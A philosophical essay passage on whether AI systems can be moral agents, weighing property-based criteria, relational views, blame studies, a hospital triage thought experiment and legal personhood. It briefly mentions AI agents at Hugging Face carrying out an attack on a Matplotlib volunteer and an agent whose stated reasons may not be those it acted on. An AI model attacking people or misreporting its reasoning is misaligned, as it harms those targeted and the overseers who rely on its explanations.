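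A list of characteristics can be patched this way unless two beings share every characteristic we are allowed to mention but only one is a moral agent. Someone who judges moral agency by relationships might accept such a pair, for example two identical robots with the same memories, one of which a family has just adopted while the other is in a warehouse. Most people would assume that the two robots were equally capable of doing wrong, or would look for a difference they had missed.

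In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), who are critics of the method, describe it in three steps: a certain property is sufficient for a moral status, an entity has that property, and so the entity has that status. This reasoning cannot exclude anything. Being a pharmacist is sufficient for having a job, but people who aren't pharmacists can have jobs too. To exclude a being, we must also claim that the property is necessary. That claim is much harder to support, and some unjust exclusions may have come from assuming it without noticing.

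Gunkel's critics should therefore worry about the more modest claim that no criterion fits the cases while also being unified, explanatory and checkable. A unified criterion rests on one idea rather than a string of exceptions. An explanatory one explains why having the characteristic enables a being to do wrong. The existing criteria tend to lack one of these virtues. Experience may help explain why an agent takes cruelty seriously, but nobody has an agreed way to check for it in a machine. Floridi and Sanders's conditions are easy to check, but they don't explain what a spam filter has done wrong.

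Repeated failure to find such a criterion is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified, true belief may still not be knowledge. For example, a man who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified, true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Philosophers have proposed new definitions of knowledge ever since without agreeing on one. People still know things, and they can usually tell whether someone else knows something.

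### Where verdicts about cases come from

We can test a criterion against cases only if we can judge the cases without it. A Kantian who says that companies are not moral agents may be applying his criterion, in which case his verdict is no evidence for it. Other verdicts come from feeling, as when someone pities a robot because it has large eyes. Others come from self-interest, since a manufacturer sued for negligence would prefer the blame to fall on its product.

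Semler asks whether we would change our verdict on TJ, the English-speaking extraterrestrial, if we found that TJ's brain consisted of gummy worms, or that someone had designed TJ in a laboratory. Anyone who changed their mind because of the gummy worms should explain what gummy worms cannot do. If they had no explanation, they were probably reacting to the strangeness of the idea.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people first decide whom to treat as significant, then "find" the properties that seem to justify the decision. This surely happens. Greeks who wanted slaves had a motive to find that slaves could not deliberate. But people also revise their decisions when they learn new facts. A manager is furious with a clerk for insulting a customer, then hears that the clerk had a stroke that morning. His anger disappears, although he had already made up his mind about her. If he had used her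 characteristics only to justify his anger, the news would have made no difference.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who concedes that people don't typically work out how they should treat a being by reasoning from its properties. But he thinks those properties, especially mental ones, help determine what treatment is appropriate. That seems right. A man may sense that his wife is ill before he notices any symptom, but she needs a doctor because she is ill, not because he sensed it.

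We should give more weight to verdicts that people with different theories share and still hold after learning more about the case. Two such verdicts are that a healthy adult who cheats a widow does wrong and that a toddler who knocks over a lamp does not. Verdicts about companies and language models do not yet meet these conditions.

### The criteria against the hard cases

The table below shows what follows if we treat each of six characteristics as the whole criterion, which few philosophers would do. Himma, for instance, says that a moral agent must have experiences, but he doesn't say that having them is enough. The last row is a guess at what most people would say.

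| Criterion | Two-year-old | Volunteer with Alzheimer's | Psychopathic swindler | Dog | Company | AI agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out means to ends | In | Out | In | In | In | In |
| Cares which of its desires wins | Out | Unclear | In | Out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Has experiences | In | In | In | In | Out | Unclear |
| Feels for others | In | In | Out | Probably in | Out | Unclear |
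| Can understand and meet moral demands | Out | In for some acts | Probably in | Out | Probably in | Unclear |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| *Most people's verdict* | Out | Divided | In | Out | Divided | Divided |

The criterion of caring which of one's desires one acts on fits the last row best. It gives the expected answer wherever most people agree and is unclear only where they are divided. But it doesn't explain what enables a being to do wrong. A man who badly wants to stick to his diet despite his love of cake cares which desire he acts on, and he could care about this without any idea that other people can be wronged.

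The ability to understand and meet moral demands helps explain this, and it fits the last row nearly as well. This criterion gives the expected answer for the two-year-old and the dog, and for the swindler if he can see that other people's interests count. Its answers for the volunteer and the AI agents are qualified or uncertain, but people are divided about those cases too. The main mismatch is the company, which would probably meet the criterion even though people disagree about companies.

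Suppose a moral agent must have experiences as well as be able to meet moral demands, as Himma and Véliz would insist. The company no longer qualifies, the AI agents remain unclear, and nothing changes for the humans or the dog, because they all have experiences. The extra requirement matters only for companies and machines, about which people's verdicts are least reliable. Philosophers therefore can't use the hard cases to settle whether experience is necessary, and have to argue about what experience contributes.

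### Clusters and degrees

One way to repair the lists is to stop looking for a characteristic that every moral agent has. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common. Chess has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall does not, and patience has only one player. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

On a cluster account, a moral agent needs enough of the features on a list but no particular one. Suppose any four of these six features are enough: understanding moral words, acting on reasons, caring about others, explaining oneself, learning from criticism and having experiences. Then the swindler, who doesn't care about others, and the volunteer, who forgets every criticism she hears, can both qualify.

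This rule excludes no one for lacking a single trait, but it is still a list of characteristics. It is equivalent to fifteen sets of conditions joined by "or", one for each way of choosing four features from six. It also makes the features interchangeable. A machine that understood moral words, acted on reasons, explained itself and learned from criticism would qualify without caring about or feeling anything. Semler might accept that result but Véliz would not, and the rule does not settle their disagreement. We could make one feature compulsory, such as grasping that others can be wronged, and let the rest vary. That is more plausible, but the compulsory feature is then an ordinary necessary condition, and we have to defend it as one.

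People usually have these features together because they acquire them as children through the same upbringing, but a machine may have some without the others. Semler observes that AI systems combine abilities in ways nobody had seen or considered before, and suggests that some combinations might produce new types of moral agency.

Another proposed solution is to treat moral agency as a matter of degree. According to Semler, Miller and Larson proposed a continuum in 2005 with human moral agents at one end and artefacts such as speed bumps at the other. They thought that a speed bump's makers have built a morally significant intention into it, but not that it is a moral agent. Peter Asaro's continuum runs from amorality to fully autonomous morality, with several grades of robot in between. Semler doubts that people and ordinary artefacts belong on one scale, or that technical progress alone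 moves a machine along it. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Semler likens relying on such progress to climbing higher trees to reach the moon.

A single scale was also a poor fit for dementia. It works better to ask which acts a being can answer for, both for the volunteer and for a military robot with no concept of a promise.

Courts still need a yes-or-no answer about whether someone can be guilty of a crime. English law sets the minimum age at ten. Children develop a conscience gradually, so lawmakers had to choose a cutoff, and people can defend it or try to change it by finding out what most ten-year-olds understand.

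### What exclusion costs

Leaving someone out of the class of moral agents excuses them, which can be kind but also demeaning. Anna, who has a mild learning disability, promises to feed her neighbour's cat and goes to a fair instead. The neighbour tells Anna's parents not to worry, because Anna doesn't know any better. But Anna does know better, and she is ashamed. The neighbour has spared her the blame but has also let her know that her promise was never worth anything. If Anna had fed the cat, the neighbour would probably have denied her the credit too, and thanked her parents instead.

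Counting too many beings as moral agents leads people to hang sows, and counting too few leads them to treat Anna like a pet. No single threshold guards well against both errors, but we do not need one. A court should have strong evidence that a person understood what she was doing and could have done otherwise before sending her to prison, while the neighbour needs much less evidence to accept Anna's apology.

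The dispensing robot loses nothing when people refuse to blame it, since it has no pride to hurt. People can demean a being only if they can wrong it, so the harm done by excluding a machine from moral agency depends on whether it is a moral patient. Gunkel is right to connect agency and patiency here. If a machine one day kept its promises for moral reasons, and minded when nobody believed it had, refusing to hold it to them would insult it.

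## Deciding by relationship and practice

Some philosophers think a being gets its moral status from how others treat it, such as by holding it to a promise, and that nobody first has to find out what the being is like inside. If they are right, whether a machine is a moral agent depends on how people and machines deal with one another.

### The relational view

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that a being's moral status depends on its relationship to us and how we decide to respond to it. They are mainly concerned with who deserves moral consideration, but Coeckelbergh (2013) also applies the view to moral agents in *The Moral Standing of Machines*.

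Coeckelbergh starts from a gap between what people believe about robots and how they behave. Most people, if asked, would call a robot a mere machine. Yet owners of Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and elderly people who have Paro, a robot seal, stroke them, talk to them and take care not to drop them. He objects that calling these people confused doesn't help us understand what they are doing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) repeats a more dramatic example from Gunkel. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and promotions to robots called Packbots and risked their lives to protect them, although they knew the robots could not suffer.

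The soldiers weren't confused, but their behaviour is weak evidence that a Packbot had moral status. Leibo and colleagues suggest that they were protecting their unit's mascot and that abandoning it would have reflected badly on them as soldiers. Regiments have felt much the same about their flags, which have no moral status.

Gunkel's version draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought ethics begins when someone meets another person's face and feels called on to respond, before working out what kind of being the other is. Levinas reserved this for human beings, while Gunkel wants to leave it open to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh emphasizes more what people bring to the meeting, such as their language and habits. For example, an engineer who calls a robot "the unit" and keeps it in a cupboard has partly decided what it is before switching it on. Coeckelbergh also thinks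 people partly create moral status by declaring it.

Some statuses do work this way. A couple is married because a registrar declared them married, and no doctor could discover this by examining them. Moral agency seems different. Declaring a toddler a moral agent might change how people treated him, but he still wouldn't understand why he mustn't push his brother downstairs.

### Virtual moral agency

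People hold one another responsible without inspecting one another's minds. Jurors go by how the defendant appears and how they imagine the events. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, concludes from this that if a robot appears to have the capacities we expect of a responsible human, we should hold it responsible whether or not it has them. He calls this virtual moral agency. It justifies only virtual blame and punishment, for which it is enough that the robot looks unhappy. He doubts that punishing robots would do much good and suspects that it would make society less humane.

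In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought no robot seemed free or imaginative enough to qualify as a moral agent, so he wanted people to blame users and designers. The agents at Hugging Face, some of which asked whether their attack was ethical, come much closer.

Jurors do rely on appearances, but as evidence of what really happened. If a man appears to have pushed his wife off a ferry, and a recording then shows that a wave threw him against her, the jury will acquit him. Coeckelbergh compares social life to the theatre, where nobody asks whether an actor really has his character's desires. But the audience doesn't call the police when Macbeth kills the king, because they know that the actor has killed no one.

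He accepts that some perceptions are more adequate than others, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning what lies behind the appearance. Two programs could rank emergency patients in exactly the same order, even if one prints a number while the other speaks in a warm voice, hesitates over difficult cases and apologises for its mistakes. If appearance decides whether a program is a moral agent, only the second might be one, and its manufacturer could easily have made it one by adding those features.

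### How people attribute agency and blame

Anyone who lets practice decide needs to know what people do. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents compared two characters at a time and judged which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or controlling itself.

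The answers varied mostly along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience covers such things as hunger, fear and joy, and agency includes planning, self-control and telling right from wrong. People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God high on agency and low on experience. They gave the robot some agency and almost no experience. They tended to think that characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience.

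Ordinary people therefore seem to separate agents from patients roughly as philosophers do, and to connect punishment with what a being can do. This fits poorly with the relational view but doesn't refute it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could answer that the respondents first decided whom they would punish and then credited those characters with self-control, and a correlation can't show which came first.

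In 2025 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported 13 studies, with more than 7,000 participants, comparing how people blame humans and robots in moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a runaway train is about to kill several miners, and a human or a robot can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. Participants thought that much the same rules applied to both, but they blamed the robot more than the human for leaving the switch alone. The researchers suspected that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot, though their evidence for this was mixed.

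People will assign blame to a robot in a story, but they can do so on a questionnaire without feeling the resentment that Strawson described. The participants had also never dealt with the robot, and nurses who had worked beside one for years might treat it quite differently.

### A death in the waiting room

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far to include machines in the practices that normally assume moral agency, such as demanding reasons, assigning blame and sharing responsibility. They want this question to replace the debate over what conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent. They find that people in that debate use "moral agent" in so many senses that many apparent opponents aren't discussing the same thing. They also find the debate of little use to anyone who has to decide how to treat a machine.

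To see how this changes the question, suppose a public hospital lets an AI agent sort the patients in its emergency department. A man of 58 arrives with back pain. The agent ranks him as non-urgent, and the nurse on duty, who has forty patients, doesn't check the ranking. Three hours later he dies of a torn aorta in the waiting room.

Someone who begins with criteria will ask whether the agent understood that the man might die, whether it could have ranked him higher, and whether it felt anything. The hospital has to decide, before those questions are answered, who will explain to his widow why he died, who will prevent another death, and who will pay.

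The agent can take part in the first task. An investigator can ask it why it ranked the man so low, as she would ask a junior doctor, and check its answer against the recorded data, since the reason it gives may not be the one it acted on. Engineers can test whether it overlooks other torn aortas that begin with back pain, and correct it. It has no money, so the hospital's insurer will have to pay. Disciplining the nurse would be unfair, since nobody could have checked forty rankings, but the managers who expected her to do so are partly to blame.

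Behdadi and Munthe mention a proposal that people can close a responsibility gap by agreeing to take responsibility. Before the hospital first used the agent with a patient, its medical director could have signed a statement that she would answer for the agent's errors. If no one had been willing to sign, the hospital would have had a good reason not to use the agent.

The new question is more useful to the hospital, and it allows mixed answers, since people can demand reasons from a machine without punishing it. But Behdadi and Munthe also recommend erring on the side of treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one, rather than excluding a real moral agent. That precaution seems sensible for deciding whom to listen to but bad for deciding whom to punish, where criminal courts err in the other direction by presuming innocence.

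### Ships, rivers and ownerless machines

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further. They think there is no fact to discover about what a person really is. On their view, a person is whatever a community treats as having a certain bundle of rights and responsibilities, and a community can include different ones for different purposes.

They give two examples from law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither law assumes that the ship or the river is conscious. The ship's bundle consists mainly of liabilities, while the river's consists mainly of duties that people owe to it.

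Leibo and colleagues want courts to be able to treat some AI agents like ships, which can themselves be defendants. Legal personhood would add little in the case of the man with back pain, because his widow can sue the hospital. But suppose the triage agent belonged to a small company whose only director has died, and the agent still sells its services to clinics and pays for its own computers. If it makes an error that kills a patient, there may be nobody to sue. A court that could seize the agent's earnings or shut it down would at least have a defendant it could act against.

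This is a good solution to a practical problem, but a seized ship has done nothing wrong. The same court order would work just as well against a machine that understood nothing. Leibo and colleagues would reply that communities also make moral persons, through unwritten norms instead of statutes, so it would be pointless to ask further what the machine really is. The strength of this reply depends on how well their view and the relational view handle people whom communities ignore or mistreat.

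### People outside the relationship

A man washes up on an uninhabited island, finds another castaway asleep, and kills him for his water. Nobody will ever blame him or learn that he existed. He still did wrong, so he was a moral agent even though no community treated him as one.

Gunkel could answer that there was a relationship, if only for a minute, and that the sleeping man's face already made a claim on his killer. But this answer gives up the idea that people confer moral status in their dealings with one another. The killer conferred no status on the man, so if he was wrong to ignore the claim, it must have existed before he responded to it.

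People can also relate to someone with contempt. If everyone in a village decides that a woman is mad and refuses to accept her promises or apologies, she can still keep or break a promise. A defender of the relational view will want to say that the villagers relate to her badly, and the obvious reason is that they are wrong about what she can do.

It is also unclear whose relationships count. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Sætra asks whether basing a robot's standing on how humans relate to it avoids human chauvinism. Coeckelbergh would also consider a machine's relations with other machines. The agents at Hugging Face treated one another as answerable in some ways, for example by respecting vetoes. If such treatment were enough, they could have made one another moral agents within days just by exchanging messages.

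### Slavery in a slave society

In a slave society, law and custom treat some people as property. If practices confer moral status, an owner who sells a slave's child seems to do nothing wrong. Critics including Müller have objected that, without fixed criteria, the relational view leads to this kind of relativism.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that all moral standards are equally acceptable. They quote the scholar Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that standards "have to be established cooperatively and renewed repeatedly". Coeckelbergh adds that moral status, once people have established it, becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will. He also thinks his view makes it easier to criticise exclusion, because it treats every ranking of beings as something people made and could have made differently.

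Stability doesn't help here, since slavery was a very stable social fact. Cooperation is more promising, because owners never worked out their standards together with their slaves. But owners didn't consult their mules either, and nobody thinks that was unjust. The difference is surely that slaves could understand the arrangement and object to it.

Leibo and colleagues also regard norms as human choices, but they point out that people may have strong reasons to prefer one norm to another. They describe the rule against treating people as mere means as something societies learned from painful experience. But they judge a way of talking about persons by its usefulness, and slavery was very useful to slave owners. To conclude that slavery was wrong, a pragmatist must also count its effects on the slaves and explain why those effects mattered even when the community ignored them.

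Their own history shows how much harm can come from separating liabilities from rights. They note that courts treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to hold them responsible for their actions. Missouri did something similar when it hanged Celia, an enslaved woman, for murder. Imposing liabilities without rights was an outrage in her case, though it wrongs nobody when the law does it to a ship. Which of these cases a machine resembles depends on whether anyone can wrong it, and a community's decision can't settle that.

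Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that slaveholders also appealed to people's true natures, as Aristotle did. But Aristotle was wrong about slaves' natures, and people could show this by pointing to what slaves did.

### Who escapes blame?

If the hospital can blame its triage agent for the mistake, its managers may hope nobody will ask about the forty patients. The operator behind the attack on the Matplotlib volunteer said he hadn't ordered it, and people accept such excuses more easily once they see a program as the culprit.

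Legal personhood could make this worse. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Roman law, which let an owner give his slave a separate fund for doing business and limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. An AI agent might have a similar fund or insurance. But suppose the triage agent's manufacturer sets aside £50,000 and a family's losses come to £600,000. If the law limits liability to the fund, the manufacturer is protected from the other £550,000 and the family bears it. A sanctioned agent might also start again as a fresh copy, much as some firms close to escape their debts and reopen under a new name. Leibo and colleagues recognise this danger and propose tracking each agent's identity and ancestry.

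A court could require a larger fund, or let the family sue the agent, the hospital and the manufacturer together. The danger comes from treating the machine as a replacement for the human defendants, but holding a machine responsible need not make any human less responsible. If two men push a stranger's car off a cliff, for example, each is fully to blame.

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost between machines and institutions. They argue that these arrangements result from design decisions and are not an unavoidable effect of using AI. They recommend that public bodies keep clear lines of human accountability, ensure staff can verify that a system is working correctly, and use AI only where it doesn't undermine the institution's purposes. Whatever the moral status of its agent, the hospital violated the second recommendation when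 it gave one nurse forty rankings to check.

Their advice is the best protection against evasion, but it doesn't show that machines can never be responsible. As Behdadi and Munthe observe, volunteering to take the blame for another moral agent's act doesn't cancel what that agent deserves. If the medical director signed for a human surgeon who then operated drunk, we would still blame the surgeon.

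### Characteristics as reasons within a practice

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote Sætra's objection that the relational view is a "camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because how we relate to something depends on its properties. They reply that they never meant to do without properties, and that what matters is how properties appear to us within a relationship. *Towards a social-relational approach* likewise relies on how people experience a robot's features rather than on knowing those features with certainty.

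People often judge by relationship and practice, but they also give reasons for changing a practice, and those reasons have to do more than describe it. Suppose a nurse proposes that the hospital stop asking its triage agent for explanations because they turn out to have nothing to do with its rankings. She is citing a fact about the agent, and telling her that the staff have always asked would not answer her.

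Different practices require different facts. The table compares the facts required for a ship, the triage agent and a nurse if each had contributed to a death.

| Purpose of the response | What the target needs | Ship | Triage agent | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the victim's family | Money, or something a court can sell | Yes | Only if someone gives it a fund | Yes, within limits |
| Removing a danger | Something that others can stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
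| Deterring harm | Conduct that changes to avoid a penalty | No | Only if its design makes it respond | Usually |
| Teaching it to do better | The ability to learn from correction | No | Yes, if its makers allow it | Yes |
| Blaming it morally | The ability to understand why the act was wrong | No | Disputed | Yes |

A court can do the first two things to almost anything. Moral blame requires more, and asking whether the triage agent qualifies raises the same dispute about understanding that the criteria were meant to settle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar face a similar problem. They adopt Rawls's conception of the person for political reasons, but whether a machine meets it still depends on what the machine can do.

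The practical approach therefore inherits some of the old difficulties. Behdadi and Munthe call one of them the demarcation problem. A rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude humans who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include them all may let in machines that don't belong. Behdadi and Munthe are unsure how serious this problem is. Suppose the hospital decides that staff should accept an apology only from someone who will remember it tomorrow. That rule excludes the triage agent if engineers clear its memory after every shift, but it also excludes a patient with Alzheimer's disease who apologizes for scalding a nurse with his tea. The nurse will accept his apology anyway because he means it, and she would have the same reason to accept the agent's apology if the agent meant it too.
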